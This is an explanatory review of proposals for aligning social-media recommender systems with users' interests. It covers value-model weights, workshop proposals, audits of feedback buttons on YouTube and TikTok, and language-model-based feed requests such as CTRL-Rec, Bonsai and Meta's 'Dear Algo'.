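# Rarely Deployed Proposals for Aligning Recommender Systems: User Controls, Bridging-Based Ranking and Friction

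## How feeds are ranked and what the workshops proposed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Such systems fill Facebook and Instagram feeds and select the next video on YouTube and the films on Netflix's home screen. Most rank items by predicting engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching for some time. Since about 2020, researchers and platform staff have met several times to discuss what else feeds could aim for. They have proposed controls that people would actually use, rankings that draw on survey answers, and bridging-based ranking, which favours items likely to build understanding or win approval across a social divide. Related proposals add friction, which is a deliberate delay, prompt, limit or extra step that makes an action such as sharing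 less automatic.

Early recommenders relied on users' ratings. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, a filter for the Usenet discussion forums, asked readers to rate each post with one keystroke and predicted a reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix later used star ratings in much the same way. But it was difficult to get people to rate every post or film, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a January 2021 account of one of the workshops, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each user's click history.

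### From billions of posts to one feed

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Several of them worked at companies that run such systems, including Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderators and automatic classifiers first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter searches possibly billions of posts for candidates that might suit the user at that moment, typically selecting a few hundred to a few thousand. A ranking model then scores each candidate using dozens or hundreds of signals about the post, the user and the context. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares the high-scoring posts with one another.

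Re-ranking is needed because the ranking model scores one post at a time. Ten articles about the same politician may each score highly, but a feed with all ten at the top would be poor, so the system moves some down to make room for other topics or sources.

Scoring is the core of the process. It rests on a value model, the formula that combines several predictions about a post into one number. Usually this is a weighted sum:

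score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities for each user from past behaviour. Staff set the weights based on how strongly they think each action indicates value.

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10, and three posts compete for the top of one person's feed. (The numbers are illustrative and come from no real platform.)

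| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| A friend's news | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Explainer on a local vote | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

For the angry post the sum is 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.65. It ranks first by a wide margin, although this user is four times as likely to like the friend's news. Nearly all of its score comes from comments and shares, which are unlikely but carry heavy weights. If every weight were 1 and the predictions stayed the same, the friend's news would come first with 0.23, ahead of the angry post (0.14) and the explainer (0.13).

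Platforms do make changes of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 decision at Facebook to stop ranking political posts higher because of their predicted comments and shares. Under that rule, the angry post in the example drops to 0.05 and the explainer to 0.10, while the friend's news stays at 0.35. The explainer now ranks above the angry post, but it has lost two thirds of its score because a rule for a whole topic also lowers the useful posts on that topic.

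Real value models are longer than this, often with hundreds of extra terms, and there is no settled way to choose the weights. Platforms would like the weights that most increase retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Finding them by experiment takes many large, long tests, so teams can try only a small part of the possible combinations. Past data are plentiful but misleading, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, because users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that analysts cannot fully observe. Stray and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers working with Twitter data treated the rarely used "see less often" button as a true sign of dislike and used it to infer what a like or a retweet was worth.

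The complaint that platforms "maximise engagement" can therefore mean several things. A company may set its overall goals in daily users or revenue. It may hold its teams responsible for changes over six to twelve months, measured against a holdout, a group of users who stay on the older version. Those teams may decide whether to launch a feature based on a test lasting a week or two. The value model also has its own weights. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these levels, which helps because a platform can rank by predicted clicks while its managers care mostly about retention.

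### Why engagement is an imperfect proxy

There is a decent case for engagement. No one uses a system that produces none, and this is as true for public broadcasters as for advertising businesses. Jonathan Stray, who led the 2022 synthesis, argued from the user's side in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. He added that no large platform had ranked by engagement alone since roughly 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee in the same interview, agreed that companies had added other signals but said that engagement still dominated.

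Clicks are ambiguous. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the story was valuable, but clickbait attracts clicks without being valuable. A person who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the dress. A comment may express thanks or fury, and the value model above gives both a weight of 5. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, a system that uses reading time to measure satisfaction will overestimate theirs. People also do things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

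Selecting hard for a proxy tends to widen the gap between the proxy and what it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already drawn high engagement. Iyer recalled in the Hendrix interview that many respectable publishers told Meta its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of.

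It is harder to establish how general the conflict between engagement and quality is. Many of the platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, and they called the relationship large. But the way posts are selected could produce this pattern. If the value model also rewards quality, a low-quality post needs high predicted engagement to reach the feed. Among the posts people see, predicted engagement and quality would then be negatively correlated even if they were unrelated in the full pool. The staff thought they had enough other evidence to infer a real conflict, strongest for political and health content. That seems reasonable, though outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

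Stray and colleagues connect this to alignment, a term from AI research for the problem of getting a system to do what its designers and users intend when nobody can specify the right action for every case. The value model put the angry post at the top of the example feed by applying its weights correctly, but those weights poorly represented what anyone wanted. Better weights would not settle the matter, because users, the people who make the posts, the platform and people who never use it want different things. Stray and colleagues list the lack of an agreed process for settling such conflicts as the first of their open problems.

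In an online discussion of this idea, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure alignment. People would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random draw from the catalogue, so in that basic sense the system is already aligned, and without a measure nobody can tell whether it is improving. Asking people what they want may not help, because they may say uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If a service followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it is unclear what the service should conclude. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing hours, so it should serve people badly only where their own spending decisions do.

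Doing better than a random draw is a very low standard, though. Another participant in the discussion had been trying to turn YouTube's recommendations off. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions* argues that giving people what their behaviour suggests they want is a doubtful goal in itself. Netflix optimises for "casual viewing" and Spotify for "lean-back listening" partly because their figures show that users prefer it, and the article argues that this makes the programmes and music worse.

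The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes a more usable test, in which someone other than the platform surveys users on whether they regret their time there or feel they lost control of it. If many do, the design is failing their long-term preferences. This test can expose a bad feed but is less helpful for choosing between two tolerable ones.

Broader measures help even less. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure among people) after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new version and people kept on the old one for six months. The engineer is therefore largely right about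 alignment as one overall quantity, although feeds may still affect well-being, since such experiments miss slow changes and changes in what publishers produce. Specific failures are easier to measure. For example, a platform can find out whether fewer teenagers receive unwanted messages from strangers and act on the result.

### Three gatherings and their proposals

Partnership on AI is a non-profit body of roughly 100 academic, civil society, industry and media organisations. In September 2020 it brought together 40 people, among them researchers, product managers from platforms, policy experts and journalists, to ask what recommenders should aim for if not engagement. Five proposals came out of the meeting, as Partnership on AI reported:

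- Build better controls, for example ones that change the mix of topics and preview which posts would come and go. Participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two percent of their users adjusted a control, so the default settings would need to improve as well.
- Agree on standard survey questions, so that people could compare one system with another.
- Pay a panel of users to answer questions regularly, perhaps daily. Volunteers tire of surveys, and those who respond are not typical.
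- Score whole feeds instead of single items, so that the system can learn what makes a good mix.
- Encourage many different feeds. Someone who trusts the BBC might choose a feed that the BBC designed, or take health information from a feed that a doctor put together.

Stray and colleagues also used a Partnership on AI workshop of about 40 people for their 2022 synthesis. This may have been separate from the September meeting, because its subject was a list of human values and the write-up they cite, Leibowicz, Sehat and colleagues' *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement* (2021), appeared ten months after the account of that meeting. Of the 29 participants who identified themselves, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, according to the 2024 journal version of the synthesis. Almost everyone was based in the United States. The organisers had expected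 this bias and tried to offset it by adding sources such as African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people.

The synthesis lists more than thirty values, from usefulness and privacy to tolerance and environmental sustainability. The authors chose not to rank the values or offer a general theory, and they ended with eight open problems. Three of these directly concern how feeds work: controls that people want to use, feedback other than behaviour, and ranking for outcomes months away instead of the next tap.

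The workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper was smaller and had closer ties to the platforms. Eighteen people met for a day, representing seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former staff of an eighth platform. LinkedIn and Pinterest employees were among the authors. The organisers had drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group spent eight hours revising them and looking for consensus. Because the conversation was off the record, the authors then searched for public evidence on each proposition, including internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Readers cannot see what the platforms' private experiments found, which is a weakness of the method. But few outsiders could have run those experiments, and the paper separates what participants reported from what public sources support.

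The group named wider use of item-level surveys and better quality scores as the two most promising strategies in the near term. Item-level surveys ask a sample of users about a particular post, for instance whether it was worth their time. Quality scores rate an item as good or bad regardless of who is looking at it. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that a classifier marked as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. The group also saw promise in diverse engagement, meaning positive reactions to an item from people who usually differ from one another.

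The third gathering had wider ambitions. On 3 April 2024 the authors of Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues' *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) met some 50 other people in New York, from universities, civil society, technology companies and government. They discussed how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might improve public conversation, and they settled on four themes:

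- collective dialogue systems, such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's short statements
- bridging systems
- moderation by communities themselves
- ways to prove that an account belongs to a human being

Of these, bridging is the most relevant to feed ranking. For the near term, Goldberg and colleagues recommended open-source dialogue tools, AI assistance for volunteer moderators and research into what makes such technology work. They proposed new bridging algorithms for the medium term and, later, rules for using AI in public debate.

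The three lists overlap, most clearly on surveys and on agreement across divides. Some of this overlap reflects shared authorship, since Stray is an author of all three papers and Iyer of the last two.

The workshops gave friction little attention. It is not among the five proposals of September 2020, and Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss it. The 2022 synthesis mentions it only in an appendix of example designs, which includes reminders to take a break, screen-time limits and prompts to consider accuracy before sharing. Goldberg and colleagues come closest. They describe software that would suggest changes to a draft or remind people of a community's rules before they post, but they present it as help for moderators. The case for friction comes mainly from other research, such as work on accuracy prompts by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, which the synthesis cites.

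## Settings and feedback buttons, and why few people use them

The September 2020 workshop put better user controls first on its list, although most large platforms already had some. A user control is a setting or button that directly changes what a person's feed shows, such as one for muting a word, blocking an account or marking a post "not interested". A like does not count, because it affects the feed only indirectly and other people can see it. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Moy identified nine common types, with wide variation between platforms, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (November 2026). Moy concluded that little is known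 about how the platforms label content or how these tools change feeds.

### What a button does to the ranking

A muted word usually works as a hard filter. The system drops every post containing the word, however likely the user is to enjoy it. The filter is predictable and easy to check, but it misses posts that use a synonym and removes posts that use the word in another sense.

A "less politics" setting can instead change a weight. Suppose a classifier picks out political posts and the setting halves their scores. In the earlier example of three competing posts, the angry political post falls from 0.65 to 0.325 and the explainer on a local vote from 0.30 to 0.15. The friend's news stays at 0.35 and moves to the top. The user was probably tired of posts like the angry one, but it still ranks second, and the explainer is now far behind both. A complete block on politics would remove both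 political posts.

Pressing "not interested" on one post often just adds to the training data. The system has to guess whether the user objected to the topic, the account, the tone or seeing the same thing twice. One way to use such presses is to train a model that predicts how likely a user is to dismiss each post, and then to give that prediction a negative weight in the value model. Say the weight is −10 and the predicted chance of dismissal is 5 percent for the angry post, 0.5 percent for the explainer and zero for the friend's news. (These numbers are invented too.)

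| Post | Normal score | Political scores halved | Predicted dismissal subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.15 |
| A friend's news | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Explainer on a local vote | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The explainer now ranks above the angry post because the model has learned something narrower than "politics". But it needs many button presses to learn that, and the user can't see what it learned.

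Platforms seldom publish which of these mechanisms a button triggers. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had this problem when it audited YouTube's buttons in 2022. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* suggests that users may read "don't recommend channel" as an instruction and "not interested" as an expression of taste. It is easy to tell when YouTube has disobeyed an instruction, but much less clear what it should do when a user expresses a taste.

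### Uptake, prompts and defaults

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where most of the platforms said that at most a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Practitioners had similarly reported one or two percent in 2020. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

Many people do not know the buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and estimated that 44 percent of such users had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it. Some buttons are also hard to find. On TikTok, the same button sits inside the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, as Kaplan, Patel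 and colleagues (2026) note in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications.

People may also avoid these controls because they don't trust them. Someone thinking of switching off "inflammatory political news" cannot tell whether that would also hide a major national story, a post a close friend shared or a favourite comedian.

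More people use controls when platforms make them more prominent. Platforms have introduced controls to new users, prompted people at certain points in a session and displayed the control on every item. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold. A tenfold increase from one percent would still leave 90 percent of users never using the controls.

Mozilla tested a simpler change, a browser extension that added a one-click "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. YouTube's own buttons take at least two clicks. People with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for people without it, but participants varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant (50 against 23) when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, but excluding people based on the outcome weakens a randomised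 comparison. It is plausible that the button doubled feedback, but this is less certain than Mozilla's word "clear" implies. Even among these volunteers, only about a third of those who had the button ever pressed it.

Defaults matter far more. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit against the company, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to switch hiding on, while 35 percent kept them hidden when that was the default. This nearly fifty-fold difference is the best evidence that low uptake is a poor measure of what people want. But it also implies that about 65 percent turned the counts back on, so inertia is not the whole explanation. The share who prefer hidden counts is probably between 0.72 and 35 percent. Hiding them had modest benefits in an Instagram study, which found 2 percent less negative social comparison and no effect on general well-being.

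Low uptake is less of a problem if the platform learns from the few people who use the buttons. Facebook tested this by training a model on "lightweight negative feedback", such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and adding the predicted dislike to its ranking, much as in the last column of the table above. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose 3.3 percent relative to the control group. Ratings for helping people understand political issues rose 3.9 percent, and ratings for leading to useful political discussion rose 4.3 percent. Viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 percent less common.

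These are good results for such a rarely used button, and most users did not have to do anything. However, the results come from leaked internal documents, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report the effect on retention.

### What audits of the buttons found

Mozilla's main experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers. The "Stop Recommending" button looked the same to everyone who had it, but the extension randomly varied what it sent YouTube for each person: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from their watch history. For a control group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, counting a recommendation as a "bad recommendation" if it was too similar to the rejected video.

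Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, compared with a button that sent no feedback. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, disliking it 12 percent and "not interested" 11 percent.

This standard is demanding because any similar video counts against YouTube, even months later and even if the person has kept watching similar videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* concedes both points but argues that these controls ought to work because they are the only tools YouTube offers for the purpose. YouTube rejected the premise, and its spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers.

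Liu and colleagues got a very different result for the same button. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. Each account then repeated a single strategy up to 40 times to remove the topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77 percent, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49 percent. None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video.

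The button that was least effective in Mozilla's experiment was therefore the most effective in this one. Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime, while Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, on any topic, and otherwise used YouTube as usual. The studies also measured different things, since a homepage can lose most of its videos on a topic while a close match to one rejected video still appears occasionally. Liu and colleagues' samples were also small, with about 50 homepage recommendations behind each figure for a topic and strategy. Mozilla's result better indicates what an ordinary user gets from pressing a button occasionally. The automated accounts show that YouTube's system can respond strongly to repeated presses, and that its buttons can remove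 most videos on a political topic from the homepage, even though the company says it does not filter topics.

In the newest audit, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the traffic that one account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, so that several accounts began with the same viewing history. In the first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them cut the share to 16 percent, and marking them "Not Interested" cut it to 4.75 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history. The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten and made no significant difference in the other five.

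After 200 videos, some accounts stopped pressing the button and began watching the topic again. In 5 of the 15 runs, they soon received significantly more of it than matching accounts that kept pressing. When the accounts had only skipped videos before, this happened in 11 runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which seems a harsh word for cooking, since people should be able to change their minds without having to change a setting. Relapse is more troubling for sports betting, even though it happened less often there. A person trying to give up gambling may watch a few betting videos on a bad evening, and the system can treat that as renewed interest, which a hard filter would not do.

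Automated accounts imitate people poorly, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. The accounts in their study did not like, share or comment, and never developed a new interest to replace the old one. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The YouTube results are more than four years old and may not apply to the current buttons.

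Surveys of how much control users feel they have cannot replace measurements of the feed. DataEthics' *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls Are Ineffective* reports that 39.3 percent of respondents to Mozilla's survey felt YouTube's controls had made no difference at all. People interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) used "Not interested" more than any other kind of explicit feedback, and some of them found platforms slow or unresponsive to it. But Stray and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vaccaro and others, which found that placebo controls with random effects could make people more satisfied without improving anything. They also cite work by Loecherbach and others (2021) in which users failed to notice even large changes made by working controls.

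### Arguments about relying on controls

People know things about themselves that their behaviour does not show. Someone who is trying to quit gambling but watches betting videos to the end looks like a fan in the data, and an explicit control is one of the few ways to correct that. People also seem to want such controls. Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, showed several prototypes to 21 Dutch news readers in focus groups. The readers wanted to adjust the profile the system held on them and to choose how it selected news. Being able to reorder a finished list did not make them feel in control.

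Controls can also give the platform better information. Cunningham and colleagues report that negative feedback, though sparse, can predict an item's quality or its survey ratings as well as social engagement does.

However, controls leave users to correct the ranking system's mistakes. With most buttons, a person has to see an unwanted video before rejecting it, and then do the same with the next one. "It seems like you routinely have to prune things away," one of Mozilla's participants said. Written requests in plain language might cover more at once, but they take more effort than buttons, which most people already ignore. A better answer is to let a model extend a few people's feedback to everyone else, as Facebook did. The drawback is that the people who press buttons are not typical, and their dislikes begin to affect other people's feeds.

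When reports and dismissals lower a post for everyone, organised groups have a reason to use them dishonestly against opponents. Muting an account gives them no such reason if it affects only the feed of the person who muted it. A 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and others found Twitter users using these signals strategically to help themselves, their accounts or a cause. Platforms have responded by capping the signals' influence and by giving users trust scores, which help decide whether a report lowers a post immediately or sends it to a human reviewer. Facebook also found that negative reactions from a diverse set of people, added up for each account that posts, identified low-quality content well. A coordinated group would find those reactions harder to fake, because it would need to recruit people who usually disagree with it.

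Some choices may harm the person making them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse that user's request for dieting videos, if research shows that such videos make the illness worse. This is a serious objection to controls that let users request more of something, but withholding the control would not protect the user, because a feed that ranks by engagement will supply the same videos to anyone who watches them. The objection is much weaker against controls that let users request less. YouTube's worry about echo chambers does apply when someone removes every opposing political view, but it is a weak reason to keep showing horror clips to a person who has rejected them.

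Legislators have started to take up the idea. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* criticises a proposed federal law that would offer little more than a switch between two kinds of algorithm. A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, quoted in *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, would require platforms to let users state their preferences unambiguously and to take all reasonable steps to follow them. Such a rule would make it hard for YouTube to offer a "not interested" button while saying that the button isn't meant to remove a topic.

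Meta's settlement with a group of US state attorneys general commits it to design changes for minors instead of relying only on parents, as Alvarez Ugarte (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation*. On 2 December, Hutchinson (2026) reported the first of these changes, an algorithm opt-out for American teenagers, in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Very few of Meta's users switched on the option to hide like counts, and if teenagers treat the opt-out the same way, very few will use it.

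## Written requests, sliders and feeds built by outsiders

Buttons correct a feed one post, word or account at a time. Some newer controls act on the whole ranking by letting people describe the feed they want in a sentence or move sliders that change the weights in the formula. Large language models made written requests practical because they can identify posts that are, for example, funny without being mean, even if nobody has built a classifier for that. Running such a model on every post for every user would cost far too much, so designers put much of their effort into running it less often.

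### Adding a request to the value model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, kept the usual value model and added one term to it:

score = usual score + (weight of the request × how well the item fits the request)

Estimating the fit quickly is the hard part. If a language model graded every item against every request, one sentence from one user could require billions of queries. Carroll and colleagues do the language-model grading in advance and train a less computationally demanding model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. They tested the method on MovieLens, a public dataset of about 32 million film ratings.

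1. A language model invents requests that MovieLens users might make. Some are for a single evening, some are permanent ("never recommend me war movies"), and some ask for films similar to a favourite.
2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films match these requests. This produced 220,000 examples.
3. Two further models learn from the examples. One turns a user's request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Training adjusts them until multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the results, roughly reproduces the score from step 2.
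4. The system computes the lists for all films beforehand. When a real request arrives, it computes one new list and multiplies.

Engineers call this pair a two-tower model. It is fast enough to search the whole catalogue. If a request only reordered a few hundred candidates, there might be nothing suitable to promote, since someone who asks for history documentaries but has never watched one may not have any among their candidates.

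The three posts from the earlier example show what the extra term does if the user asks for less political anger and more posts about local decisions. The fit scores here are invented.

| Post | Usual score | Fit with request | Total, request weight 0.2 | Total, request weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| A friend's news | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
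| Explainer on a local vote | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

With a weight of 0.2, the angry post stays on top, and the user would probably think the control was broken. With a weight of 0.5, the explainer moves to the top. A platform would normally choose this weight by experiment, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set it themselves.

In their own tests, they got better results by ranking the films twice, once by the usual score and once by fit with the request, and blending the two positions. They gave the request a weight of 0.995. If the two weights add up to one, a person's past ratings get a weight of only 0.005, but that can still change the order in a list of 87,000 films. A film that came first for the request and 80,000th for the person's taste would score 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 80,000, or about 401. One that came 300th for the request and first for taste would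 score about 299 and rank higher, since lower scores are better.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films, then tried two versions of the recommender for eight minutes each. Both versions had filters for genre and decade, and one also accepted written requests. On seven-point scales, participants rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. Their sense of control rose from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7, with no significant increase in effort. They marked 16 percent of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14 percent with filters alone, but the difference was not significant.

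Carroll and colleagues conclude that written requests improved control without reducing engagement. But a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate change in engagement, and ratings of control are weak evidence because even placebo controls can make people more satisfied. Films the participants had already seen fell from 15 to 5 percent of recommendations, which is better evidence. People can also say what they want more easily when they have sat down to choose a film than when they are glancing at a feed.

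A simulation tested how far requests could change a feed. A program adjusted one MovieLens user's recommendations to make them more like another user's. Filters closed much of the gap, and adding written requests closed roughly 30 to 45 percent of what remained. But a language model wrote those requests while looking at the target list, and few people know what they want that precisely.

### Bonsai and the work of describing a feed

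Bonsai does not use the user's past behaviour at all. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built it at Princeton for Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter whose open technical standard lets outsiders supply feeds.

When someone asks for posts about quantum computing research and European politics, a language model begins with a planning stage, in which it proposes sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and writes rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of these. The sourcing stage collects up to 100 posts per source from the previous four days and checks for new ones every half hour. In the curating stage, a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules. A post that matches something the user strongly prefers gets at least 8, while one the user never wants to see gets 0 and is left out of the feed.

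Bonsai's ranking stage ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines each post's positions in the three rankings. The user chooses how much each measure matters by picking a preset, such as "Focused" or "Fresh". Popularity is likes plus twice the replies plus three times the reposts, so other people's engagement still counts.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators who checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions judged 70 percent relevant and 16 percent irrelevant. Another 7 percent should have been excluded. Bonsai's filtering was far from perfect, but the alternatives can be worse. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts. Bonsai let this participant read researchers' posts about their work without seeing their political posts, whereas muting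 the researchers' accounts would have hidden both.

Some participants also felt free to like and reply again. On most platforms, a like is both a message to a friend and a signal to the ranking system, and people who know this start to ration their likes.

The main drawback was the effort required. Four participants worked on their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. Five were content with the first version and barely changed it. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either abandoned it or started another. One participant wanted more control but said "I also want to continue to be lazy". Others struggled to put a preference into words, or disliked seeing it written down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health but felt that writing this down was wrong, because other people could not ignore the conflict.

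All but one of the participants were academics, who were unusually comfortable with writing instructions. The comparison was also easy for Bonsai, since Bluesky's ordinary engagement-based feeds are weaker than those of Twitter or Instagram, as El Malki and colleagues note. The clearest lesson is that people want to state a few important preferences and let the system work out the rest. Several participants asked for this combination, and CTRL-Rec provides it by keeping the usual score.

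### Meta's versions

Meta has released several tools that combine requests with ordinary ranking. One began as a joke on Threads, its rival to X, where users frustrated with their recommendations wrote posts addressed to the algorithm as if it were a god that could grant wishes (Small, 2026, *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature*). Meta made this an official feature in February 2026. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed.

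In June, Meta added "Your Algo", which lets people request changes to their feeds without other users seeing the requests. People can choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days. The feature launched in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel instead starts by listing the topics the system predicts a person will like, and the person can add or remove topics. Instagram tested it from October 2025 and then opened it to all American users of Reels, its short-video feed, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* says it reached the main feed in early June 2026. In a statement carried by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram explained that the panel depends on language models, which can name a cluster of posts in ordinary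 words. The list makes a bad guess easier to correct because the user no longer has to wait for an unwanted video to appear.

On 13 October, Facebook added a box where users can describe what they want in plain language. It also began asking follow-up questions when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. These questions are a sensible fix because the system no longer has to infer what the person objected to.

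It is unclear how many people use any of these tools. Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) gives the number of users but not how many had ever written to Dear Algo. Older controls rarely reached more than a few percent of users. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to seldom-used controls while its ordinary ranking continues unchanged. In Meta's case this is an unproven suspicion, and usage figures and independent tests would be the obvious way to check it.

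### When behaviour contradicts a request

A person may ask a feed for less of something and then watch it. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and later opens one related article, the system has to give more weight to either the request or the click.

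A formula like CTRL-Rec's gives an answer that no one chose. In the table above, the explainer leads with 0.75 when the request has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the user gets drawn into a few arguments, and the system raises its estimate of the chance that they will comment on the angry post from 6 to 12 percent. The post's usual score rises from 0.65 to 0.95, and its total reaches 1.00. The request keeps the same weight, but the angry post ranks first again. The relapses in the TikTok audit followed a similar pattern.

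Meta combines written instructions on Facebook with its existing signals, so behaviour could outweigh a request there too. For Threads, PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how much weight a request gets, how the system handles conflicting requests or what happens after the three days. Briefly's *Threads' new 'Dear Algo' feature*, a summary of a report in The Verge, advises people who want the new content for longer to interact with it, which implies that behaviour takes over again once the request expires.

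Letting requests expire has some merit, because people change their minds and forget old settings, and a request written in a bad mood should not shape a feed for years. A limit of a few days is about right for someone avoiding spoilers but much too short for someone giving up gambling.

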